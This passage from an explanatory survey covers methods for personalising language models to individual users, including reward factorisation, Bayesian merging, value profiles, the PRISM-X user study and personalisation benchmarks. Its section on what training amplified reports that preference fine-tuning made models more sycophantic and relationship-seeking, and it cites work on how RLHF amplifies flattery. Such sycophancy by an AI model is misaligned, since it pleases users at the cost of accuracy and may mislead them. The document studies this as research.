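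| | Pair 1 (0.8, 0.4) | Pair 2 (0.2, 1.0) | Pair 3 (1.0, −1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara (1.5, −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Dev (−1.0, 1.0) | −0.4 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Ema (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In every row, the third entry is five-thirds of the first minus the second. This holds for any user whose taste depends only on detail and warmth, so the first two entries determine the third. Patterns like this show how many base functions are needed to fit the data.

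Real tables are less convenient. They record which response a person chose, not by how much they preferred it, and most cells are empty. PReF therefore proceeds in three steps:

1. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds two small tables whose product comes close to the observed one. One holds provisional weights for each user, and the other holds provisional differences for each pair.
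2. A neural network learns to predict the provisional differences from the text, so that it can also score responses nobody has rated.
3. Further training adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

When the researchers skipped the first step and started from random values, results varied much more between training runs.

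Different sets of base functions and weights can produce the same scores. Cara's score is the same whether the system gives her weights of 1.5 on detail and −0.5 on warmth, or 0.5 on "detail plus warmth" and 1.0 on "detail minus warmth". A learned base function therefore need not match any quality that people have a word for.

Barreto and colleagues proposed the same weighted sum at about the same time, and *LoRe* (2025) describes a closely related method. Barreto and colleagues also tried putting personal weights on features taken from an ordinary reward model, trained without information about who made each choice. This did no better than the generic model. Their theory also gives a reason to recruit many raters. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each makes, because the data still covers only those people's tastes.

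### Estimating a new user's weights

Once the base functions are fixed, a new user adds only a few unknown weights. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. The penalty on large weights matters here too, because without it a user who always picked the more detailed response would get an infinite weight on detail. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also learn a good starting point for the weights. They repeatedly adapt the weights to a few of a training user's choices, test them on that user's other choices, and move the starting point so that the next adaptation works better.

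PReF chooses each question in light of the previous answers, whereas VPL gives every user the same set. It looks for the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. When questions vary one quality at a time, the information about that quality's weight is

β + the sum, over past questions, of p × (1 − p) × (difference in the quality)²

where β is the strength of the penalty and p is the predicted probability of one of the answers. The uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of this sum. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the user has answered four questions that differed by 1 on detail and not at all on warmth, each with p = 0.5. The information is 1.1 for detail and 0.1 for warmth, so a question about warmth is about 3.3 times as uncertain and should come next. In simulations, 15 questions chosen by this rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

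The weights can then steer a language model without retraining it. The simplest method generates many responses, scores each with the user's weights and shows the one with the highest score. Another adjusts the probabilities of the next token as the model writes.

### Simulated users and 28 volunteers

Most of PReF's tests used simulated users. In the Attributes dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise and formal answers. PReF scored 77% after five answers from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. VPL started higher, at 78%, but stopped improving at 80%. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to do equally well.

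PRISM's participants did not rate the same pairs, so a table of their ratings would have had almost no overlap. The researchers instead had a language model play the participants, with 50 simulated opinions per pair. PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones in 76.7% of comparisons after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the results measure how well PReF fits a model's simulation of each participant.

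The test with real people had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each saw two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights on base functions that came from the simulated Attributes users. The other 15 pairs compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a personalised revision of it, and the volunteers did not know that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

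This is encouraging for 15 questions, but volunteers never saw a revision made for somebody else, so some of the advantage could come from a style that most of these fairly similar people liked. Some volunteers chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, obtained worse results with PReF. PReF predicted 62.7% of new users' choices in PRISM's real ratings, against 64.5% for a generic reward model. They also used reward models to guide a 7-billion-parameter language model as it wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and measured word overlap with the real titles. PReF scored 45.8, the generic reward model 46.0, and the unguided model 45.5. Putting eight of the researcher's earlier examples in the prompt instead gave 48.9.

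These results are compatible with the volunteer study, because Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF to score unfinished text, and the real PRISM ratings lack the overlap it needs. But they suggest that PReF's success depends on unusually complete data, and that a developer should try examples in the prompt first. Examples are not always enough. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its number of adverbs. With ten examples per user, their weighted-sum model predicted about 70% of choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same number of examples in the prompt, did no better than chance. It is probably easier for a language model to imitate a researcher's titles than to infer that a user dislikes adverbs.

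### Keeping a distribution over the weights

After a few answers, many sets of weights may fit a user's choices. If the more detailed response in every pair was also the warmer one by the same amount, no number of answers would show which quality the user cared about. PReF takes this uncertainty into account when it chooses questions, but steers the model with a single best estimate. Variational reward factorisation keeps a distribution over users, and *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a distribution over weights on named qualities.

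Bayesian pairwise merging starts with a library of expert models, each trained to do well on one measure. The library for summarising radiology reports has 29 experts, and the one for writing stories has 16. A user's weights are positive and add up to one. The prior over these weights treats all the measures alike, and each choice the user makes updates the distribution through Bayes' rule. The method averages the experts' parameters using the mean weights, which produces one personalised model without further training or data from other users.

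With 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalised models beat an equal mixture of experts in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. Ten choices were enough to produce some gain on all three tasks.

Estimating a distribution over weights did not improve the output. Shen and colleagues also fitted the same choice model without a prior, which gives a single best estimate. With 100 choices, the simulated users preferred the Bayesian version to this one in 28.4% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, and in fewer than half on the other tasks. The Bayesian mean weights varied less between samples of choices, but they probably stayed too close to the equal mixture.

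The uncertainty estimates are sound but not very informative. In simulations that satisfied the method's own assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten choices. Intervals based on the prior alone were about as accurate and about as wide, so ten choices hardly narrowed the range. In the only human check, one of the researchers judged stories while following two different descriptions of a reader.

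### Criteria that change with the question

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), developed at Alibaba, writes new criteria for each question, whereas Bayesian pairwise merging fixes its list of qualities in advance and PReF fixes its base functions after training. P-GenRM is a language model that reads a few of the user's earlier choices and any stated preferences, describes what the user probably wants in the present situation, and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. It then scores each response against the criteria. During training, it was rewarded for both predicting the user's choice and covering the user's stated preferences.

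Zhang and colleagues published P-GenRM's analysis of one user. For a request to recommend music, P-GenRM assigned 10 points each to creativity and breadth of ideas. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it used neither criterion and assigned 15 points to a new one, philosophical engagement. Helpfulness had the highest weight, 30, for both requests.

P-GenRM's accuracy on real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, varied with the number of earlier choices it was given. It was 59.8% with one preference pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A generic reward model with the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 67.2%, so P-GenRM needed three pairs to beat it. With one or two, it seems to have inferred too much from too little evidence. Accuracy may have levelled off because the model couldn't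 use a fourth pair, so the result doesn't show that three choices reveal everything about a person.

P-GenRM's advantage over the generic reward model was smaller on PRISM, at 65.3% against 63.3%. Averaging 16 analyses of the user with eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Using only the similar users gave 66.9% and 57.7%, well below P-GenRM's ordinary scores. Both datasets also somewhat overstate the benefit of personalisation, because their creators selected users whose choices seemed suitable for it.

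### Named values

Learned dimensions can capture tastes that no researcher thought to list, but they need data from many users, and someone has to interpret them. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label PReF's dimensions, its labels included contrasts such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits the researchers had built into the data. Dimensions named in advance are readable from the start, so a user could in principle correct a wrong weight, but they can't represent a taste missing from the list.

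Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, take their dimensions from psychology, using the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include achievement, security and tradition. A 57-item questionnaire measures how important each value is to a person relative to that person's average. The researchers selected 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and used a language model to help write 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict.

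The method multiplies each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the request. A language model rates relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone scores 1.5 on tradition, 1.0 on security and 0.8 on achievement, and asks whether to leave a steady job. If the relevance ratings are 0, 1 and 0.5, the products are 0, 1.0 and 0.4. The prompt then names security and achievement and leaves out tradition, even though tradition matters most to this person. The prompt also names relevant values that the user ranks low, so that the model gives them less emphasis.

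A model judge rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the user's own. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.372 with selected values and 0.292 with the full profile. Demographic data gave 0.133, about the same as no personal data (0.131). Adding fine-tuned components for the selected values raised the correlation to 0.522, but a model judge rated the reasoning 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 without personalisation.

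The full profile contains everything that the selection does, so the result supports the earlier point that a system must also pick out what matters. The test somewhat favours selection, because the same relevance ratings decide which values go into the prompt and which count in the score. Human readers noticed a much smaller effect, rating the presence of the targeted values on a six-point scale at 4.62 in personalised responses and 4.44 in ordinary ones. Nobody asked people whether they preferred advice that matched their own values, so the study shows that a model can express a profile but not that doing so helps.

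### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a user enjoys jokes in short answers but is irritated by them in long ones. With one base function for humour and one for length, adding a joke changes the score by the same amount whatever the length, so no pair of weights fits this user. Adding a third function that measures humour only in short answers would make a fit possible.

The same remedy works when a user prefers a moderate amount of something. If a user's ideal length is a, their score might be −(L − a)², where L is the length of the answer. This expands to 2a × L − L² − a². The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. Two base functions, L and L², can therefore represent any ideal length, with weights 2a and −1. A base function can also depend on the prompt, so the model can represent tastes that differ between topics.

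The limit is therefore how many weights a few answers can determine. Barreto and colleagues point out that a system with too many functions may in effect learn a separate reward model for each training user, without learning anything general enough to help a new one. On the simulated PRISM data, with 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from using more than six functions.

Some preferences are also hard to split into parts. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. A weighted sum also lets any quality compensate for any other, so enough warmth can make up for a factual error unless the weight on accuracy is very large. Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that two conflicting values may partly cancel out if a system simply adds them.

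### Why some users gain more than others

A user whose weights are close to the average gains little from personal weights, because a generic model already suits them. Barreto and colleagues found that the benefit of personal weights grew as their simulated users' tastes became more varied. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed.

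The base functions may also miss what a person cares about. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this as a reason some volunteers were nearly indifferent, since the study varied only a small set of stylistic traits. Those volunteers may equally have had small weights on the traits it did vary, like the person in the example who picks A 52% of the time. Asking more questions about the same traits would help confirm weak preferences, but finding a preference that the base functions don't capture requires new ones.

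In the value-profile study, responses were a better match for users who prioritised care for others or tolerance than for those who prioritised power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the model's standard training already favours caring, cautious advice. The gap remained with every method they tried, although results improved for all users.

Training that optimises only average performance can widen these differences, because common tastes dominate the average. Cai and colleagues counter this by giving more weight during training to users whose choices the system predicts badly. This should help people with rare but consistent tastes, but it cannot help those who choose almost at random.

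## PRISM-X: personalised fine-tuning judged by the people it was trained for

Most results so far come from predicted choices, simulated users or small groups of volunteers. *PRISM-X* tested personalised fine-tuning on 530 people from 52 countries, all of whom had supplied some of the training data two years earlier. Each person compared a model fitted to their own ratings with three other models, without knowing which was which. One of those three was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, so the experiment could measure how much the individual data added.

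### The PRISM ratings

The training data come from PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), a set of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries that several of the earlier tests also used. The researchers recruited these people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first completed a survey about their background and described in their own words how an AI system should behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six short conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that was controversial where they lived.

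Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. The study collected 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per person. Someone who gave one answer 80 and another 55 preferred the first, so the ratings convert easily into the comparisons used in preference training.

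The models had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that participants would not simply reward length. This limit also left little room for them to show a preference for detailed answers. The sample is also limited to English speakers and is more White, Western and educated than the world's population.

The qualities participants said they wanted in the survey correlated only weakly with the qualities they later gave as reasons for their choices. This difference may partly reflect the design of the task, but it suggests that a person's description of their ideal assistant imperfectly predicts which answers they will rate highly. Methods that learn from the ratings might therefore capture preferences that a written profile misses.

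### One model with an embedding for each user

*PRISM-X* used P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues developed P-DPO as part of their P-RLHF (personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback) framework.

DPO relies on a link between scores and probabilities. Suppose a developer trains a language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. The best possible result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for the score gives

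r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of scores.

P-DPO makes those probabilities depend on the user. For a prompt x, a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the score difference for user u is

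d(u) = β × ln[π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x)] − β × ln[π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x)]

and training minimises the average, over all recorded choices, of

loss = −α × ln σ(d(u)) − (1 − α) × ln σ(d(u₀))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model, which has no data about the user.
- σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A.
- u is the person who made the choice, and u₀ is a generic user who stands for everyone.
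- β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. A larger β means a smaller move.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts of the loss.

The first part of the loss is small when the model correctly predicts a person's choice using their identity. The second part uses the same choice without the identity, so it is ordinary pooled DPO. *PRISM-X* set both α and β to 0.5.

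Ada prefers short answers and Ben prefers long ones. The first part of the loss is lowest when the short answer scores 2.2 points higher than the long one for Ada and 2.2 points lower for Ben. With β at 0.5, this makes the odds of a short answer rather than a long one 81 times higher than the starting model's for Ada, and 81 times lower for Ben. The second part is lowest when the two answers score the same for the generic user, who also stands in for newcomers, so that user keeps the starting model's odds.

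The user enters the model through an embedding made of ten learned vectors. The software places these in front of the prompt as if they were ten extra tokens, although they do not correspond to any words. *PRISM-X* trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a separate embedding would take 40,960 numbers per user. P-DPO avoids this by building every embedding from shared components:

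eᵢ = wᵢ₁ × V₁ + wᵢ₂ × V₂ + … + wᵢ₁₀ × V₁₀

All users share the components V, and only the ten weights w are specific to user i. Training adjusts both, along with a small add-on to the language model. The weighted sum resembles reward factorisation, but it produces an input to the language model instead of a score. Because the components are shared, a person with few ratings can benefit from what the system has learned about others.

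Li and colleagues first tried P-DPO, with a different type of embedding, on data from ten people who had rated summaries. They relabelled the data so that seven of the ten always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary fits the three people's relabelled preferences perfectly, because nothing is shorter, but it's useless to a reader.

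Li and colleagues also trained on PRISM and had GPT-4o play the participants. Their version closest to the one in *PRISM-X* used only identifiers, without written profiles. It won 51% of comparisons with ordinary DPO in a test on 20 users and 65% in a test on 70. These figures may overstate the method's advantage. Their main PRISM results count a tie as a win for both sides, and if these figures do too, two equally good models that tied 30% of the time would each score 65%.

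### Four models side by side

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned. They resembled the full group in age, gender, education and region. Each compared four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, with Meta's own preference training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after ordinary DPO on all the PRISM ratings.
- **Personalised:** the same model after P-DPO, with the participant's own embedding.
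- **Prompted:** a Llama model with a user profile in its input. The researchers randomly varied its size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and whether the profile held only demographics or also the participant's own instructions and a summary of their past choices.

Participants held four conversations with each model. Three were of the same types as in PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover as a separate type. In each, the participant typed one opening message, saw a response from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The models had anonymous labels, and the researchers shuffled their positions.

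| | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen first after one response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of top rank after the conversation, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, relative to generic (points out of 100) | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly willingness to pay, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but the personalised model was rated only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.8. Three quarters of the personalised model's advantage over the generic model came from training that ignored who had made each choice. In head-to-head comparisons based on the full rankings, the personalised model beat the generic one 59% of the time and the pooled one 51% of the time (49% to 53%).

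The evidence that the personalised model was any better than the pooled one is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant for ratings, borderline for first choices and willingness to pay, and not significant for top ranks. The size of the rating gap also depends on how the researchers handled technical faults, which affected 6.7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model. The 1.46-point gap is statistically adjusted for these faults. Without adjustment, the gap is 4.0 points, because participants gave very low ratings to a model that failed to respond. Dropping every trial with a fault reduces the gap to 0.7 points, and dropping every participant who encountered one reduces it to 0.4.

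The experiment is so informative because it includes a pooled model. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited all 5.78 points to personal data. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with 28 volunteers had no such comparison.

Even the 1.46-point difference may not be due entirely to personalisation. The personalised model used the participant's identity, but it also had ten extra trained vectors in its input and a different loss from the pooled model. A fifth model with another participant's embedding would have separated the effect of identity from the effects of these other changes.

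Participants' ratings of personalisation were also a poor guide to which models had information about them. They rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences and be personalised to them. The pooled model, which had no data about the person it was answering, scored 5.5 points above the generic model. The prompted model, which had a written profile, scored 3.9 points below the generic model. After the opening message, the response people liked best also felt the most personalised in 79% of trials. People seem to have inferred personalisation from how much they liked an answer, so a survey asking users whether an assistant "knows" them may mostly measure satisfaction.

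### Why the prompted models did badly

The poor result for prompting comes from small open-weight models and unoptimised prompts. The researchers expect prompting to work better in commercial assistants, which use much stronger models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning beats the kind of personalisation most people encounter.

Neither a richer profile nor a larger model improved ratings in the experiment. Adding the participant's own instructions and a summary of their choices to demographics made no significant difference, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. Out-of-date profiles are an unlikely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences. A more likely explanation is that the prompted models wrote the shortest answers.

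### How much of the advantage is length

The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones. All were instructed to write about 50 words. Among responses with similar style scores, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57.

This is enough for a rough calculation. The fine-tuned models' first responses were 49 characters longer than the generic model's, so length alone predicts an odds ratio of

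1.57^0.49 ≈ 1.25

The observed ratio for the personalised model was 1.46, which is about 31.8% divided by 22.0%. Dividing this by 1.25, the ratio predicted from length alone, leaves 1.17 for everything else. The same calculation for the pooled model reduces 1.31 to 1.05. The prompted models' answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, and the ratio predicted from that difference is 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

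The researchers also added length directly to their statistical models, with similar results. All figures in the table are relative to the generic model.

| | Personalised | Personalised, adjusted for length | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of first choice | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of top rank | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating (points) | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

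The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on all three measures. The researchers interpret this as evidence that individual embeddings capture tastes beyond a liking for longer text. That fits the first choices, where the pooled model's advantage disappeared, but it fits the other two measures less well, because the pooled model kept most of the same advantage there. After adjustment, the two fine-tuned models had equal odds of a top rank, and their ratings differed by only 0.7 points. Most of the remaining benefit therefore comes from preference training in general.

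Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Over a whole conversation, preference can also affect length, because people may talk more with a model they already like and so draw more text out of it. The first response avoids this second problem because the models wrote it before the participant had reacted to any of them.

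### What the training amplified

To find out what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the models' conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy, which included avoiding disagreement; relationship-seeking, or acting as a friend instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences; specificity, or giving concrete, tailored content; and opinionatedness, or taking clear positions. Repeated gradings agreed closely, so the grader was consistent, but people might not give the same scores.

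The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the generic and prompted models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity, and 0.11 lower on opinionatedness. These are moderate increases from a low level, with the personalised model averaging 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking.

Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of the first three traits, even after adjustment for length. Multiplying the increase in each trait by the rating points associated with it gives a rough estimate of that trait's contribution.

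| | Increase in fine-tuned models | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters per conversation) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points, out of an average difference of about 6.9 between the fine-tuned models and the other two. The calculation treats correlations as causes, so the individual figures are only approximate. Still, they suggest people liked the fine-tuned models mainly because their answers were longer and more specific. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for perhaps a quarter of the difference.

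That quarter matters because these traits may please people without benefiting them. *PRISM-X* measured immediate reactions to conversations that could be as short as two minutes, so it cannot show whether a more agreeable or friendlier model is good for someone over months. Participants' behaviour in the experiment is only weak evidence. They wrote slightly more to the personalised model than to the generic one and were somewhat more likely to address it first, but the model they gave the most attention was often not the one they said they preferred.

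The increase results from preference training on PRISM. The figures combine the two fine-tuned models, so they do not show that personal data made a model more sycophantic.

DPO can amplify a mild preference, so a model can end up flattering most of its users even if none of them strongly prefers flattery. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, and the starting model writes each equally often. The score difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. Fully trained with β = 0.5, the model would write the flattering response 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty, such as β = 0.1, it would do so 88% of the time.

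It is less clear whether human choices favour flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes much the same path, in which biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic model, but describes the existing evidence as mostly observational. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three other collections of human choices and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

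Removing flattering examples might not prevent sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a DPO dataset in which 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses agreed with the user. Models trained on it still learned sycophantic agreement, apparently from faint signals spread across many examples.

*PRISM-X* adds firmer evidence that training can increase sycophancy and relationship-seeking. It compared the same model before and after training on known data, in conversations with the same people, so the training very probably caused the increase. It doesn't identify which feature of the ratings was responsible. Longer answers also tended to score higher on both traits, so part of the increase may have come with the extra length.

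### Individual or pooled preferences

The small margin between the fine-tuned models is directly relevant to Gârbacea's argument that language models should learn individual preferences. She adds that pooling harms minorities more as the number of traits grows. If people split 60/40 on each of three unrelated traits, only 22% are in the majority on all three, and with ten traits fewer than 1% are.

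Gârbacea also considers the objection that pooled models are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people already use them. She replies that satisfied users have no personalised system to compare them with and may not realise how much better one could be. *PRISM-X* gave people that comparison, and they preferred the personalised model to the pooled one about 51% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with her stronger claim that pooled training partially satisfies everyone and fully satisfies no one. *PRISM-X* raised the possibility that training on the contradictory wishes of a global population might make a model worse for each individual, but found that the pooled model was clearly better than the generic one. Gârbacea's main figure for the benefit of personalisation, a 15–30% improvement, comes from LaMP, a benchmark that uses tasks such as reproducing the headline a particular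 journalist wrote, rather than testing whether people prefer a model's answers.

The margin may be small because people mostly want the same things. In the original PRISM survey, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54. If most ratings depend on the qualities people agree about, an individual embedding has little to add, and people with opposite tastes, like Ada and Ben, would be unusual.

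The researchers also suggest that the pooled model was already partly personalised. People with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a model can learn which style suits which kind of question without knowing who is asking. Returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as before, which would have helped the pooled model most. If so, the personalised model should have had a larger lead in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which were missing from the training data. Its lead in ratings was about 1.6 points there and 1.4 points elsewhere, too small a difference to support this explanation. But this test is weak, because a person's way of writing may reveal something about their tastes whatever the topic.

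A third possibility is that the data were too limited. There were 46 ratings per person, but after the opening turn both responses came from the same model and were often similar, so the most informative ratings came from each person's five or six opening messages. The 50-word limit also hid some differences in taste. Barreto and colleagues' finding that a model needs more data to distinguish between users is consistent with this explanation. *PRISM-X* calls for larger and denser data to find out where personalised fine-tuning helps most.

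The average could also conceal a large benefit for a few people. The gain would still be 1.46 points if one person in ten gained about 15 points and everyone else gained nothing. Gârbacea argues that overall satisfaction hides this kind of variation. Her claim can't be refuted with an average margin. Testing it requires separate results for people whose tastes are far from the majority's, and enough of those people to distinguish a real benefit from noise.

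Under what she calls bounded personalisation, a system could adapt its tone, length and level of detail to the user, while accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. Sycophancy is difficult to place within these bounds. A warmer tone is a matter of style, but agreeing with a mistaken user makes an answer less accurate, and a single rating can reward both. Pooling does not avoid this problem, because the pooled model learned from the same ratings.

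In use, the personalised model needs only ten extra input tokens, compared with 175 to 581 for the written profiles. But it requires a lasting record of who made each choice, and it offers nothing individual to new users until they have rated some answers and the developer has trained an embedding for them. *PRISM-X* suggests that a developer who can collect ratings from a varied group of people gets most of the benefit by pooling those ratings.

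## Benchmarks, simulated users and model judges compared with real people

Experiments like *PRISM-X* are slow and expensive, so few researchers run them. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. All 31 tested their systems on fixed datasets. Eighteen used invented users, and 17 used model judges, which are language models that grade other models' responses. Only two included a study with real users. Most published claims about personalisation therefore depend on how well automatic measures match people's judgements.

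### Similarity to a text the user wrote

One common measure compares a model's output with something the user actually wrote. LaMP, the benchmark that has models reproduce journalists' headlines, works this way. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts shared words. In its simplest form it is

2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the user's text)

Suppose a columnist's real headline was "Why cities should ban cars". The output "Cars have no place in cities" shares two words with it and scores 4/11, or 0.36. The output "Why cities should not ban cars" shares five words and scores 0.91, although it means the opposite.

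Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the texts instead of the words, which helps with paraphrases. But *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) points out that they still cannot allow for several answers that would all suit the same person. They also need a reference text, as *PerQ* (2025) notes, and someone who asks a chatbot a question has not written the answer. Balepur and colleagues add that these metrics treat the user's own text as the best possible output. A researcher, for example, might well prefer a generated title to their own.

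### The swapped-profile test

Giving a model a user's records may raise its score even if it has learned nothing about the user. For instance, a journalist's old headlines also show the model what headlines in general look like. The swapped-profile test checks for this by replacing the user's records with someone else's and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

The result depends on whose records the researchers substitute. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) observes that another person's history usually differs in subject as well as in preferences. For example, replacing a football writer's records with a food critic's removes the material about football along with the writer's personal style.

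Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, matched each of a user's records with other people's records on task, subject, relevance to the current request, length and, where possible, date. They did not match on what the person had done, such as the headline they wrote or the rating they gave, because those choices reflect personal taste. They then measured how much the records increased the log-probability that a fixed language model assigned to the user's real text, compared with using no records.

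| Records in the prompt | Gain per token |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Other people's, matched | 0.024 |
| Other people's, chosen at random | 0.012 |
| Another person's whole profile | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 makes each token about 4% more probable on average. Using matched records from other people gave a gain of 0.024, so more than half of the improvement seems to come from having a relevant example, regardless of who wrote it. The remaining 0.017 is the estimated gain from using the person's own records. A random swap would have put this estimate at 0.029, and swapping the whole profile would have put it at 0.036, about twice the matched estimate. The matched estimate excludes the 12.5% of records that had no suitable match, which may include the most distinctive ones.

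The balance also varies between tasks. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* describes an earlier experiment on LaMP in which relevant records from other users improved results on two tasks and worsened them on four.

A matched swap is good evidence that a system uses something specific to the person. But in these experiments the target is a text the user wrote, so the test, like ROUGE, cannot show that the user would prefer the result.

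### Accuracy in predicting preferences

Most tests of variational preference learning and reward factorisation measured how often a reward model picks the response a user prefers from a pair. The meaning of this accuracy depends on how the researchers made the pairs. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make pairs in which the two responses differ only in how well they suit one person. They started with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with about five criteria derived from what that user said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

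Five annotators rated the responses on a five-point scale. The chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the personal criteria, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the pairs differ slightly in general quality too.

Without any data about the user, the most accurate model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria often overlap with what anyone would consider good advice. For instance, one user's criteria for a question about work included communication with their supervisor, which most advisers would recommend anyway. With the user's criteria in its prompt, the same model scored 98% to 99%. An accuracy of 75% on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of personalisation, and personal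 data has clear room to help only above that level.

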